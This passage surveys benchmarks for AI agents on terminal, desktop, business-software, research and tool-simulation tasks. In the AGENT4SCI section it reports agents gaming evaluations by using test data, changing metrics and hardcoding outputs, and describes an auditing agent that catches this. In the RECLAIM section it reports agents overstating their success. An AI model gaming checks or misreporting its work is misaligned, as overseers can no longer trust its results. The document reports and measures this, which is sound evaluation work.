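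This format is flexible because anything a script can check afterwards can become a task. The test script is therefore critical, since a poorly written one might check that a file exists but not that its contents are right. Epoch AI reports a separate score for each combination of model and harness.

In June 2026 Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness. Version 3.0 was much harder, and the best listed score is Claude Opus 5's 42.7%. The Terminal-Bench team then released version 4.0, which repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. The team removed two because they were too easy, two because their solutions were public, two because models refused them, and two because of quality or compatibility problems it could not resolve. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach.

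Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on version 4.0, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8% and GPT-6 Astra with 58.2%. That version has 66 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, so Opus 5.5 led Sonnet 5.5 by the equivalent of two tasks. On version 4.1, a system called Copilot Fusion leads with 71.2%, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are tied for second with 65.8%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. The increase from 42.7% on version 3.0 to 64.8% on version 4.0 overstates how much the models improved, because it reflects more time and repaired tasks as well as a stronger model.

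### Operating websites and desktops

WebArena, from 2023, tests how well agents do office work on six websites that evaluators run on their own machines, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for storing code. The agent clicks, types and moves between pages to carry out instructions such as finding the total a customer spent in one month or changing the price of a product. The grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one, or checks the site's data for the change. Because the sites are private copies, agents can post messages and place orders without affecting anyone, and evaluators can restore the sites after each run.

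In the first tests of WebArena, an agent based on GPT-4 completed 14% of the roughly 800 tasks, compared with 78% for people. The benchmark has since become less prominent. Anthropic still gave it a section in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but the only computer-use benchmark in R&D World's June comparison is a revised version of OSWorld.

OSWorld, from 2024, extends the idea to a complete desktop. Each of its nearly 400 tasks begins in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs a real operating system and ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A setup script opens the files the task needs. The agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. When it finishes, a grading script examines the resulting files or settings. If the task is to remove the background from a picture, the grading script would open the saved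 image and check its pixels.

In the original OSWorld study, the best system completed about 12% of tasks and people completed about 72%. On the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, Mythos Preview scored 85.4% and Mythos 5 scored 85.0% by June 2026. Both scores are above the human figure, but the comparison is rough because the revision changed some tasks. The two models' scores differ by fewer than two tasks.

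The successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 longer workflows and allows 500 steps for each. Claude Opus 5 has the highest score on the Snorkel AI page, with 44.3% at its highest effort setting, more than seven points above its 36.9% at the next listed setting.

### Business software with long workflows

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *SaaS-Bench* that earlier web and desktop tests overestimate agents because the tasks are short and the software is simple. SaaS stands for "software as a service", meaning business programs that employees use through a browser. Their benchmark, released in May, installs 23 real open-source programs for work such as accounting, customer records, healthcare administration and project management. Of its 106 tasks, 99 involve at least two of the programs.

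The developers filled the programs with public datasets or with invented records that fit each program's structure. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the tasks, and human experts revised them, carried them out and compared the results with the grading code. The agent receives the instruction, web addresses and passwords. It works only through the browser and can't query the databases directly. Before each run, the software restores the programs to the same initial state.

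In one task, the agent processes an expense claim for $10,350 by approving it in the personnel system, recording a bill and a payment in the accounting program, and logging the finished job in the customer database. The grader scores weighted checkpoints, such as whether the bill has the right items and whether the outstanding balance is zero. Most checks apply fixed rules to records or documents, and a language model judges the outputs that rules can't assess.

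The benchmark reports two scores. The resolved score follows the same all-or-nothing rule as ThinkingBox, so one failed checkpoint makes it zero. The checkpoint score gives partial credit. If checkpoint i has weight w_i and result c_i, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

checkpoint score = (w_1 c_1 + ... + w_N c_N) / (w_1 + ... + w_N)

Claude Opus 4.6 earned 16 of 20 points on the expense claim, for a checkpoint score of 0.80, but its resolved score was zero. It had dated the bill March 19 instead of March 20. The agent noticed the wrong date at step 124 and planned to correct it, but it didn't check whether the correction had worked, and its final message gave the date as March 20. The run also failed a second check, but Shi, Li and colleagues attribute only one of the two failures to an error by the agent. Some of the zero scores may therefore reflect the grading as well as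 the agent's work.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average checkpoint score, 43.9%, but resolved only four of the 106 tasks (3.8%). GPT-5.4 also resolved four, with an average checkpoint score of 37.0%.

Shi, Li and colleagues explain the gap with a formula. If each of N checkpoints has an independent chance p of passing, all of them pass with probability p^N, which is only 0.54 when p = 0.95 and N = 12. They conclude that scores near zero are mathematically inevitable at current levels. The formula gives the right intuition but doesn't fit the data. With p = 0.44 and N = 12, an agent would resolve about one task in 19,000, far fewer than the four in 106 that Opus 4.7 resolved. Checkpoints tend to pass or fail together, because some tasks are easier than others and because one mistake can cause several failures.

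A second task shows how this happens. The agent had to bill a company, Arcturus Digital, but in the accounting program it created a customer named after the company's contact, Elena Vasquez, and attached two invoices and a payment to her. The grader searched for a customer called Arcturus Digital and found none, so the invoice, payment and balance checks failed too. The agent lost 10 of the 33 available points, although the check for the customer itself was worth only one. The program's report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000, which the agent took as proof of success. A bookkeeper would probably want the name corrected but not consider the invoices missing.

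Most failed checkpoints in the benchmark involved records the agent never created, while wrong values were less common. Agents also passed fewer checkpoints late in a task than early on. Taking more steps didn't guarantee a higher score. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 324 steps and scored 23.3%, while Opus 4.7 averaged 175 steps and scored 43.9%.

These results come from models available in May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. SaaS-Bench also limits agents to a browser, whereas a company could give its agent direct commands for the accounting program, as the simulated companies do, and avoid many of the difficulties with forms and menus. SaaS-Bench is therefore good evidence about agents that must use software built for people, but weaker evidence about how much office work agents could do with better tools.

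### Projects from professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* covers the widest range of work of these benchmarks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) announced it in June with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields derived from the US government's classification of occupations. More than 250 specialists helped build it. They submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks, along with the input files and the finished result. Engineers turned each accepted project into a runnable task, which other experts then reviewed. About 320 tasks were still waiting for that review when the paper appeared.

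The organisers accepted only tasks with a checkable result. They say they would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because nobody could say objectively whether a game met the request. Reproducing an existing game is acceptable because a program can make the same moves in both versions and compare the results.

Each task runs on a virtual machine with four folders. One contains the inputs, one the software, and one is for the agent's output. The fourth holds the reference result, which the agent can't see. The agent can type commands, write code, search the web and operate graphical programs. Most graders begin with a condition that the output must meet before it earns any credit:

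score = g × q

Here g is 1 if the output meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't, and q measures quality from 0 to 1. When an agent writes instructions for a machine that cuts metal, the condition might be that the cutting tool never collides with anything, and q might measure how closely the part matches the design. A part that closely matches the design still scores zero if the tool would have collided with something. A language model grades the minority of outputs, such as videos, that a fixed program can't assess, and it answers narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall impression.

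In the June results, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness completed 24.0% of the public tasks, including 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest. Of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures that Sun and colleagues examined, about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents often avoided it and wrote their own scripts instead, even when they lacked the specialist knowledge to do that well.

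Scores have risen quickly. On the archived leaderboard for the original 147 public tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 26.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2%. Opus 5.5 also completed six of the 38 hardest tasks, while most systems in June had completed none. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra now leads on version 1.1, a revised set of 122 tasks, with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. The difference between first and third place is about one task.

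The revised set also seems to be easier. Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% on it, five points more than on the original, so comparing 24.0% in June with 47.5% now would exaggerate the progress. Even so, the best agents complete far more of the tasks than they did six months ago, though they still fail more than half.

### Comparing the environments

| Environment | Realism | Ease of checking | Time and cost | Exposure of answers | Best listed score |
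|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (GAIA, BrowseComp) | Live web, but artificial questions | Very easy; one short answer | Minutes for GAIA, often longer for BrowseComp | High; questions and answers can spread online | About 91% on BrowseComp |
| Code repair (SWE-bench) | Real faults in real programs | Easy to run, but tests can be wrong | Minutes to hours | High for public projects, whose fixes are online | 95.5% on Verified, 80.3% on Pro |
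| Terminal (Terminal-Bench) | Real commands, tasks written for the test | Easy with a good test script | Minutes to hours | Moderate; some solutions have become public | 71.2% on version 4.1 |
| Websites and desktops (WebArena, OSWorld) | Real interfaces, mostly short tasks in the first versions | Moderate; needs a script for each task | Minutes in the first versions | Moderate; tasks are public | 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0 |
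| Business software (SaaS-Bench) | Real programs with partly invented records | Difficult; many checks per task | Often more than 100 steps | Moderate; code is public | 3.8% fully resolved, in May |
| Professional projects (*Agents' Last Exam*) | Projects that experts had completed | Difficult; needs a custom grader | Often an hour or more, and several dollars | Lower; about 90% of tasks are private | 47.5% on version 1.1 |

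The benchmarks closest to professional work tend to be harder to check, because the result may be a set of linked records, a circuit board or a film. Fair graders are easiest to build for tasks with a single short answer, but few jobs consist of such tasks. BrowseComp, for example, measures persistence in searching very well but shows little about whether an agent can weigh conflicting evidence and write a useful report.

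Runs are easier to repeat on frozen copies of websites than on the live web, and private tasks help keep answers from leaking. The private pool in *Agents' Last Exam* gives only limited protection to the scores quoted here, which come from public tasks. The organisers plan to replace the public set about every six months. If a model then scored much lower on the new tasks, one possible reason would be that it had been exposed to the old ones.

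Cost varies more between models than between benchmarks. On the original *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, a full run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost an estimated $1,340, or about $9 per task. GPT-6 Luna completed 25.0% of the tasks for $21, while Claude Fable 5 completed 25.7% for $4,340, about 200 times as much. Claude Fable 5's score may be too low, because Anthropic could have served a weaker variant during the test. Artificial Analysis, whose own index mixes several kinds of task, reports a cost of $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting.

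### What a saturated benchmark can still show

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. The ceiling can be below 100%. If faulty graders reject correct work on a fraction b of the tasks, a system that does everything right will score 1 - b. With b = 0.05, the ceiling is 95%, and a system that scores 98% must have passed some of the faulty tasks by some means other than correct work, such as remembering the expected solution.

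Terminal-Bench applies the idea to individual tasks, treating a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it on five attempts out of five. The rule is strict. If nine models each had a 90% chance of solving a task on any attempt, all 45 attempts would succeed less than 1% of the time, so the task would nearly always stay in the benchmark. Removing the saturated tasks lowers every model's score, even though no model has become worse.

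Evaluators also retire whole benchmarks. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the telecom tasks from τ²-bench to a list of legacy tests. A retired benchmark can still reveal problems. If a developer's new harness lowers a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 95% to 80%, something has probably broken. The same test can compare small, cheap models that still fail many of its tasks. When models all score highly, evaluators can compare their cost, their speed and the share of tasks they solve on every attempt. Old scores also record progress, such as the rise on OSWorld from about 12% to 85% in roughly two years.

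High scores on a saturated benchmark show that agents can do most of its tasks, provided that the graders are sound and the answers haven't leaked, but not that they can do longer or less familiar work with the same tools. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench when Sun and colleagues published their paper, but it completed 23.3% of the 105 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam* that run on Linux and suit command-line agents.

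## Simulated laboratories and computational research tasks

In a research task the agent has to find something out, so the evaluator needs a question with a hidden but definite answer. The designers of a simulated laboratory create one by writing a rule into the software and giving the agent instruments whose readings depend on that rule. The readings may be noisy, and each may use up part of a budget. The agent then submits a conclusion, and the grader compares it with the rule.

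*ChemWorld* (2026) distinguishes simulators that test whether an agent can carry out laboratory procedures from those that test whether it can discover an unknown rule. ScienceWorld, from 2022, is closer to the first kind. It has 30 types of task at the level of elementary school science, such as turning a liquid into a solid by putting water in a freezer, and the agent doesn't need to form a hypothesis to complete them. *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar text-based world where the agent does need to form hypotheses.

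### A hidden rule in the Reactor Lab

DiscoveryWorld has eight themes at three levels of difficulty, with five versions of each combination, which makes 120 tasks in total. The versions have different hidden values or objects, so an agent can't reuse an answer from another version. In the Reactor Lab theme, the agent has to start reactors by tuning each one to the resonance frequency of its crystal. It has four crystals and five instruments, and nobody tells it which instrument matters. In one version of medium difficulty, the hidden rule is

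frequency = 96 × density reading + 102

Suppose two of the reactors already have the right frequencies, 390 and 582.

1. The agent collects the crystals and measures them with each instrument. The density readings for the two tuned reactors' crystals are 3 and 5.
2. It calculates the slope, (582 - 390) / (5 - 3) = 96, and then the constant, 390 - 3 × 96 = 102.
3. A third crystal has a density reading of 7, so the agent predicts a frequency of 774, tunes the reactor and tries to start it.
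4. If the reactor starts, the agent uses the same rule for the last one.

The third step is a real experiment, because only testing a prediction on another crystal can show which property matters. A straight line fits any two points, so if the first two crystals also differ in temperature, a rule based on temperature would fit them equally well.

Jansen and colleagues score the steps, the outcome and the explanation separately. The table compares a *ReAct* agent using GPT-4o with human scientists on the medium Reactor Lab task.

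| Measure | What earns credit | Agent | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Steps such as measuring every crystal and changing the reactors' frequencies | 44% | 78% |
| Completion | Finishing the task | 0% | 60% |
| Knowledge | Stating that frequency depends on density, and giving the formula | 20% | 36% |

The scientists completed the task more often than they explained it, because those who got stuck sometimes tried one frequency after another until one worked. In a task about plant nutrients, the agent succeeded in 60% of runs without ever stating the rule. Grading only on completion would have counted these successes as discoveries.

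The process score is a weaker measure of whether the agent chose informative experiments, because it gives credit for using every instrument, including irrelevant ones, and for taking a density reading that the agent then ignores. On the hardest tasks, the *ReAct* agent earned 63% of the process points but 10% of the knowledge points.

Some failures had little to do with science. In separate tests of simple skills, such as measuring an object or finding a room, the same agent succeeded only 60% of the time. GPT-4o is also an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

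### A simulator with missing physics

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests whether agents notice that a scientific model is wrong. It gives the agent a plate of unknown material, the data from one heating experiment, and a program that simulates how heat moves through the plate. The agent can design four more experiments and fit the program to the results. It then reports three properties of the material, such as its conductivity, each with a range it is 95% sure contains the true value.

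In some tasks the program lacks an effect that the plate has, such as a glued joint or a conductivity that changes with temperature. The plate is itself a more detailed simulation, so the evaluators know the exact answer. For a range from l to u and a true value y, all as base-10 logarithms, the score is

score = (u - l) + 40 × (distance from y to the range, or 0 if y is inside it)

Lower scores are better, and an agent does best by reporting its uncertainty honestly. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025 and a wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60. A narrow range that misses the true value, such as 1.15 to 1.25, scores 8.66.

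The current models did well when the program's physics was complete. The next table shows how often their ranges contained the true value when some physics was missing.

| Model | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | Not tested |

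One practice task illustrates the difference between the models. The plate's conductivity rose with temperature, but the program treated it as constant. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The true value at room temperature was 0.70. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the effect the program ignored nearly disappears, and reported 0.70. Opus could have come close with the data it already had, since extrapolating its two results to zero heating gives 0.71.

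Telling the Claude models to widen their ranges made no difference, so Opus was not simply too reluctant to admit uncertainty. Describing Astra's approach to Opus and Sonnet cut their typical error by a factor of 2.5, but their ranges also became narrower and contained the truth about as rarely as before. More reasoning helped much more. At its second-highest effort setting, Opus wrote about 13 times as many tokens, and its ranges nearly always contained the truth. But length alone is not enough, because Qwen wrote even more at its default setting and still did badly.

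The current Claude models and Astra also correctly predicted another hidden measurement in every run with missing physics. They would all have passed a benchmark that graded only predictions, including the models that were usually wrong about the material.

### Copies of real laboratories

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) bases its simulations on the records of real laboratories. Each of its 52 tasks splits a laboratory's notebooks, data and papers at some point in the work. The agent receives what the researchers had before that point, and the grader compares the agent's report with what the researchers found later.

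The agent can describe any experiment in ordinary language. A second AI agent simulates the laboratory by looking up the recorded result or, if the researchers never ran that experiment, using programs fitted to their data. When Wan and Zhu replayed requests from the real laboratories, its replies differed from the records 2% of the time, compared with 41% for a language model that had only the task description. They also hid some recorded conditions in three tasks and rebuilt the programs without them. For conditions outside the remaining data, the median error was 2.47%. This is good evidence that the simulation is accurate for experiments close to the records, but not for very different ones.

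Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, averaging 45.0 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.2. The tasks are solvable, since a sequence of experiments taken from the records scored 97.8. They can't be solved from memory alone, since Opus passed none of them without a budget for experiments.

Of the 16 runs in which Opus scored zero on tasks that require experiments, 12 failed because of a bad experimental decision. The most common mistake was accepting an explanation without testing it. In one task, a measurement of sugar in oysters came out about 30% too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but never tested the one-microlitre transfer that delivered only about 70% of the sample. Doubling the budget turned only two of Opus's failed runs into passes.

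Wan and Zhu also had Opus write a plan before each run. Opus earned 87% of the available points on decisions the plan had stated in full, and 62% on decisions the plan had not mentioned. When a fully planned decision still lost points, Opus had usually done the experiment as planned and then misread or misreported the result. Grading only the plan would have missed both these lost points and the points Opus earned on decisions the plan had not mentioned.

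Some experiments are also slow and impossible to undo. In *SlowLab* (2026), an agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. It has to start new crops before it knows how the earlier ones turned out, and it can't stop a crop early without a loss.

### Biology research at a computer

Much research consists of reading papers, searching databases and analysing data, so evaluators can test these tasks with real material, without simulating instruments. In July 2024, the research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions about such tasks in biology. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) presents the set as a test of practical research skills.

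*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced LAB-Bench with about 1,900 harder tasks. Agents now write their own answers and often have to find the source themselves. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task.

Questions about scientific figures come in three forms: with the image, with the whole paper, or with neither. Comparing results across the three helps to show which step is difficult. The models of early 2026 read figures well when given the image, did worse when they had to find it in the paper, and did worst when they had to find the paper too. Search and code tools improved scores on questions about papers, patents and clinical trials, but models still had difficulty extracting the right record from a specialised database.

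*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) extends the tasks to whole studies in computational biology. The agent receives a research goal, a general plan and the raw data from a published paper, and has to produce results such as tables of gene activity. A program compares 138 such outputs across 20 tasks with the published results. Edison Scientific, which developed the benchmark, reports that the first 13 models scored between 0 and 0.48 out of 1, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring highest. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Because the published results are the standard, an agent could lose points for making a different but defensible choice in the analysis.

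### Reproducing published results

Computer science papers are another source of realistic tasks, because their experiments run entirely on computers. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers from one 2025 conference. For example, an agent might have to train an image classifier using the paper's method and reach an accuracy close to 79.42%. The benchmark groups papers by what their authors released.

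| What the authors released | What the agent must do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| Data, but no code | Write the code, train and test | 15% |

Four agents attempted each paper once and reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts. They rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allowance. The most common mistake, in 63 runs, was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. In 46 runs the agent carried out the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong model or file.

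In another 76 runs, the agent followed the right procedure but got a number too far from the published one. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these misses were the agents' fault, because nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same computers. Different hardware, random variation or an error in the original paper could also explain them. Even if none were the agents' fault, the success rate would rise from 18% to at most 37%.

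The agents' reports sometimes overstated and sometimes understated their success. MiniMax-M2.7 reported success in 43 runs, but the grader confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, reported 19 successes but had 27. The grader was a language model that traced each number back to the program that produced it, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so RECLAIM doesn't show what the leading models can do.

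Reproducing a result means getting the same finding from the same data, while replicating it means testing the claim on new data, which may show that the claim was wrong. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tried to replicate. The original claim held up in 20 of them and did not in the other 19.

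The benchmark tracks the agent's work through 3,128 checkpoints. The agent extracts the claim and methods from the paper, looks for new data, plans and runs the analysis, and decides whether the claim replicates. GPT-5 earned 95% of the points for running the analysis and reached the same verdict as the human team in 30 of the 39 studies. An agent that always gave the same verdict would have agreed with the human team in at most 20.

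Finding data was much harder. For the 19 studies whose new data were online, GPT-5 found at least one necessary source in 12 and every necessary source in only three. The evaluators then supplied the data, so the low success rate did not affect the later stages. In most of those studies, an agent working alone would have had to stop or continue with the wrong data.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that translating the original analysis code into Python helped agents get it to run, but translation mistakes sometimes changed the numbers and led to the wrong verdict even when the code ran. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so current agents may be better at both searching and translating.

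### Improving published models

AGENT4SCI, from *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents can improve on a published result. An agent gets a paper, its code and data, and the best model published with a scientific benchmark, then has 12 hours and eight powerful processors to improve the model's score. The 20 benchmarks cover 11 fields, with tasks such as forecasting carbon in forests and identifying minerals in images.

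In a pilot study, agents worked directly in the original code repositories and gamed the evaluation in five of 12 tasks. They reported results from only the easiest test cases, used test data to choose a model, changed the metric or wrote the desired outputs into the program.

The researchers then divided the work among three agents. The first improves the model using only training and validation data. The second runs the finished model on test data that the first never sees, and the third audits the transcript for cheating. The researchers also repaired the code and fixed the data split before the runs. The auditors flagged no cheating in the main experiment. They caught every known case in the pilot transcripts, which makes it less likely that they missed cheating in the main experiment. The design doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hiding the test data and how much from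 clearer code and rules.

On each benchmark, at least one of four agents improved the result. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average gain, 10.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 6.8% and GPT-5.4 with 4.4%. Two large gains account for more than half of Opus's average. Its median gain was 5.6%, and it made the result slightly worse on two benchmarks. Some of the smallest gains may be due to chance, especially when only the best of the four agents is counted on each benchmark.

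Most of the gains came from standard engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate or using a larger model. Agents described routine techniques as creative ideas, left processors idle, and spent much of their time making small changes to the first approach that worked.

Written guidance aimed at these habits raised the average gain from 10.4% to 20.1% for Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for GPT-5.4. On a task about electricity networks, Opus used the guidance to build the laws of electrical circuits into the training, and its improvement rose from 64% to 91%. Zhong and colleagues wrote the guidance after studying failures on the same benchmarks, so it might help less on new ones. GPT-5.4 did worse with the guidance on several benchmarks.

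### From the computer to the laboratory bench

RECLAIM applies fairly directly to machine-learning research, because reproducing a machine-learning paper on a computer is the same kind of work a human researcher would do. Computational tasks cover only part of laboratory science. The data are real, including their noise and mistakes, but somebody else has already prepared the samples and operated the instruments. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LABBench2 leaves out the physical work.

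Simulators can include only the parts of laboratory work that their designers thought to model. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulator that tracks material amounts, pipette tip state, equipment layout and elapsed time. An agent can use it to discover that a container will run dry, but its records would not show a chemical reaction failing for some other reason.

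In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) used the same agent system with a real instrument and with a replay of that instrument's data. The experiment compared 24 recipes for a dye and included four controls. People prepared the samples, and the agent chose the order of the measurements, sent them to the instrument and interpreted the results. It once worked for more than eight hours without a message from a researcher. It also recognised two likely failures in transferring samples, and its ranking of the ingredients matched one from conventional analysis.

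In the physical experiment, a researcher told the agent to measure all 28 samples, so the experiment did not test how well it could prioritize them. Liu and colleagues tested this in the replay by limiting the number of measurements. The agent reached the best recipe at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

The two parts of the study therefore support different claims. The test on the real instrument showed that the agent could handle imperfect measurements, and the replay showed that it could choose among samples efficiently. Neither part shows that success in the replay predicts success in a real laboratory. A replay can reproduce faults in the original data, but it can't produce new kinds of instrument failure. The physical test covered only one reaction, with a single sample of each recipe.

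*LabEvolver* (2026) also moves from simulation to a physical robot, but the tasks change. The simulated tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-based world of household chores, while the robot pours liquids and adjusts the acidity of solutions. Because the tasks differ, comparing the two success rates would give little evidence about transfer. A direct test would be to run several agents on the same experiments in both settings and check whether those that did best in simulation also did best in the laboratory.

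Such a test would also need to distinguish the agent's contribution from the equipment's. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, attributes much of the autonomy of existing automated laboratories to reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and software that handles errors. An agent that succeeds in one of these laboratories could fail in another that relies on a person to notice a blocked tube or a mislabeled sample.

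## Replacing live tools with snapshots and simulations

An evaluator can't exactly repeat a test whose tools are live services. Search engines reorder their results, companies shut down services and website owners redesign pages, so a drop in an agent's score may reflect a change in the agent or in its tools. Many benchmarks therefore replace live tools with a simulation or a snapshot, which is a frozen copy of web pages, data or software.

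### Measuring the drift

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured drift by regrading the same saved agent runs over time. Its 77 tasks are everyday requests, such as recommending a bag under $75 for a full day of backpacking, and the grader checks an agent's claims against the current version of the web pages it cites. One set of runs averaged 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. Five gradings of another saved set differed by less than one point, so inconsistent grading can't explain the 7.6-point drop. Most of it must come from changes to the web, such as new prices.

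The researchers also ran three agents again after 30 days and graded the new runs promptly. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents ranked in the same order. The old answers had gone out of date, but the tasks had not become harder. An evaluator who regrades an old run is therefore likely to underestimate the agent. Comparing runs from different dates seems safer if each is graded promptly, at least over a month.

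Over longer periods, whole tools disappear. ToolBench, from 2023, let agents call thousands of public APIs, the interfaces that programs use to reach online services. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retried the APIs in early 2024 for *StableToolBench*, and only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Many services were unavailable or refused authorisation, though some failures came from errors in the benchmark's documentation files. On the group of tasks the researchers reran, every method scored below its published result.

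Drift can also make a correct agent look wrong. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that a change in a site's data can invalidate a task's stored answer, and that defences against bots, such as CAPTCHAs, can interfere with a test.

### Recorded replies

The simplest substitute for a live tool is a recording of its replies. If a flight-search tool has a recorded reply for flights from Boston to Denver on June 3, an agent that makes exactly that search gets the same reply every time. If the agent searches for June 4 instead, there is no recorded reply, and the designers have to choose between returning an error, making a live call and inventing a reply.

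StableToolBench handles a call in four steps.

1. The software looks for a stored reply to the same call, with the same tool and arguments.
2. If it finds none, it calls the real service.
3. If the real service fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible reply, using the tool's documentation and up to five recorded examples.
4. The software stores the new reply, so a later agent that makes the same call gets the same result.

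These 2024 results involve old models, but they show how often agents make calls that have no recorded reply. With only ToolBench's original recordings, the software found a stored reply for about 12% of calls. After the researchers added replies from many more runs, the rate rose to about 97% for agents whose earlier runs had supplied some of the replies, but only to between 76% and 91% for newer models. If each call independently had a 76% chance of a match, 94% of ten-call runs would include at least one call with no recorded reply.

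When the researchers disabled half of the working tools, agents' scores fell sharply without the substitute replies but barely changed with them. Stable scores can still be wrong, however. If GPT-4 Turbo invents a flight for June 4, every later agent that makes the same search gets the same flight.

### Frozen document collections

A frozen collection of documents can handle more unforeseen requests than a recording can, because a search program can run any query over it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a collection, *BrowseComp-Plus*, for the long search questions in BrowseComp. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Human annotators checked the pages and searched for missing ones. The researchers kept 830 of the 1,266 questions and added misleading pages from related searches, bringing the collection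 to 100,195 documents.

If an agent searches for something the collection lacks, the search program still returns the five closest matches. On the live web, the agent might prove the answer from a page that neither o3 nor the annotators found, but it can't do that in the frozen collection.

With the documents fixed, the researchers could change only the search program. They compared BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings.

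| Model | Correct with word matching | Correct with meaning-based search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it was given all the supporting documents, so most of its failures came from not finding those documents. On the live web, an upgrade to a commercial search engine could produce gains like those in the table without any change in the model.

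The scores also depend on the size of the collection. Chen's team expanded it to almost 9.8 million documents and retested two weaker models. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with meaning-based search and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with word matching. The team concludes that the smaller collection ranks the search programs correctly. That holds for these two models, but Qwen3-32B's gain from using meaning-based search instead of word matching shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, so the smaller collection exaggerated the benefit of better search.

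Frozen collections also go out of date. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared snapshots of the main repository for LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. The repository held 11,037 documents in October 2024 and 3,628 a year later. A test based on the older snapshot could mark an agent wrong for describing how the software works now.

### Self-hosted copies of software

Evaluators can also run their own copy of the software, as WebArena does with its six websites. If a copied flight-search site stores flights for the whole month, an agent can search for June 4 and the site's ordinary code will find the right flights. The same code can reject a booking with no passenger name, even if the test's designers never considered that mistake. But a link to an airline's own website may not work, and there are no other customers to take the last seat. UniACE, the shared harness for seven benchmarks, makes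 snapshots optional.

Designers have to recreate outside events, and they can get this wrong. Some tasks in GAIA2, a successor to GAIA, depend on simulated events during the run. Shi and colleagues found that their adapted version never triggered these events. On all four GAIA2 tasks that reached their human reviewers, every run timed out whatever the agent did.

Self-hosted copies of websites go out of date, as document collections do, but old versions can be used to test how well agents cope with change. *TimeWarp* does this with past versions of the web, which avoids waiting years for real sites to be redesigned.

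### Tools imitated by a language model

An emulated tool needs no working software, because a language model writes its replies. It can respond to any request, including the search for June 4 flights, but it makes up the flights. Its replies also have to be consistent with each other. If the agent books an invented flight, the booking should appear when the agent later checks its reservations.

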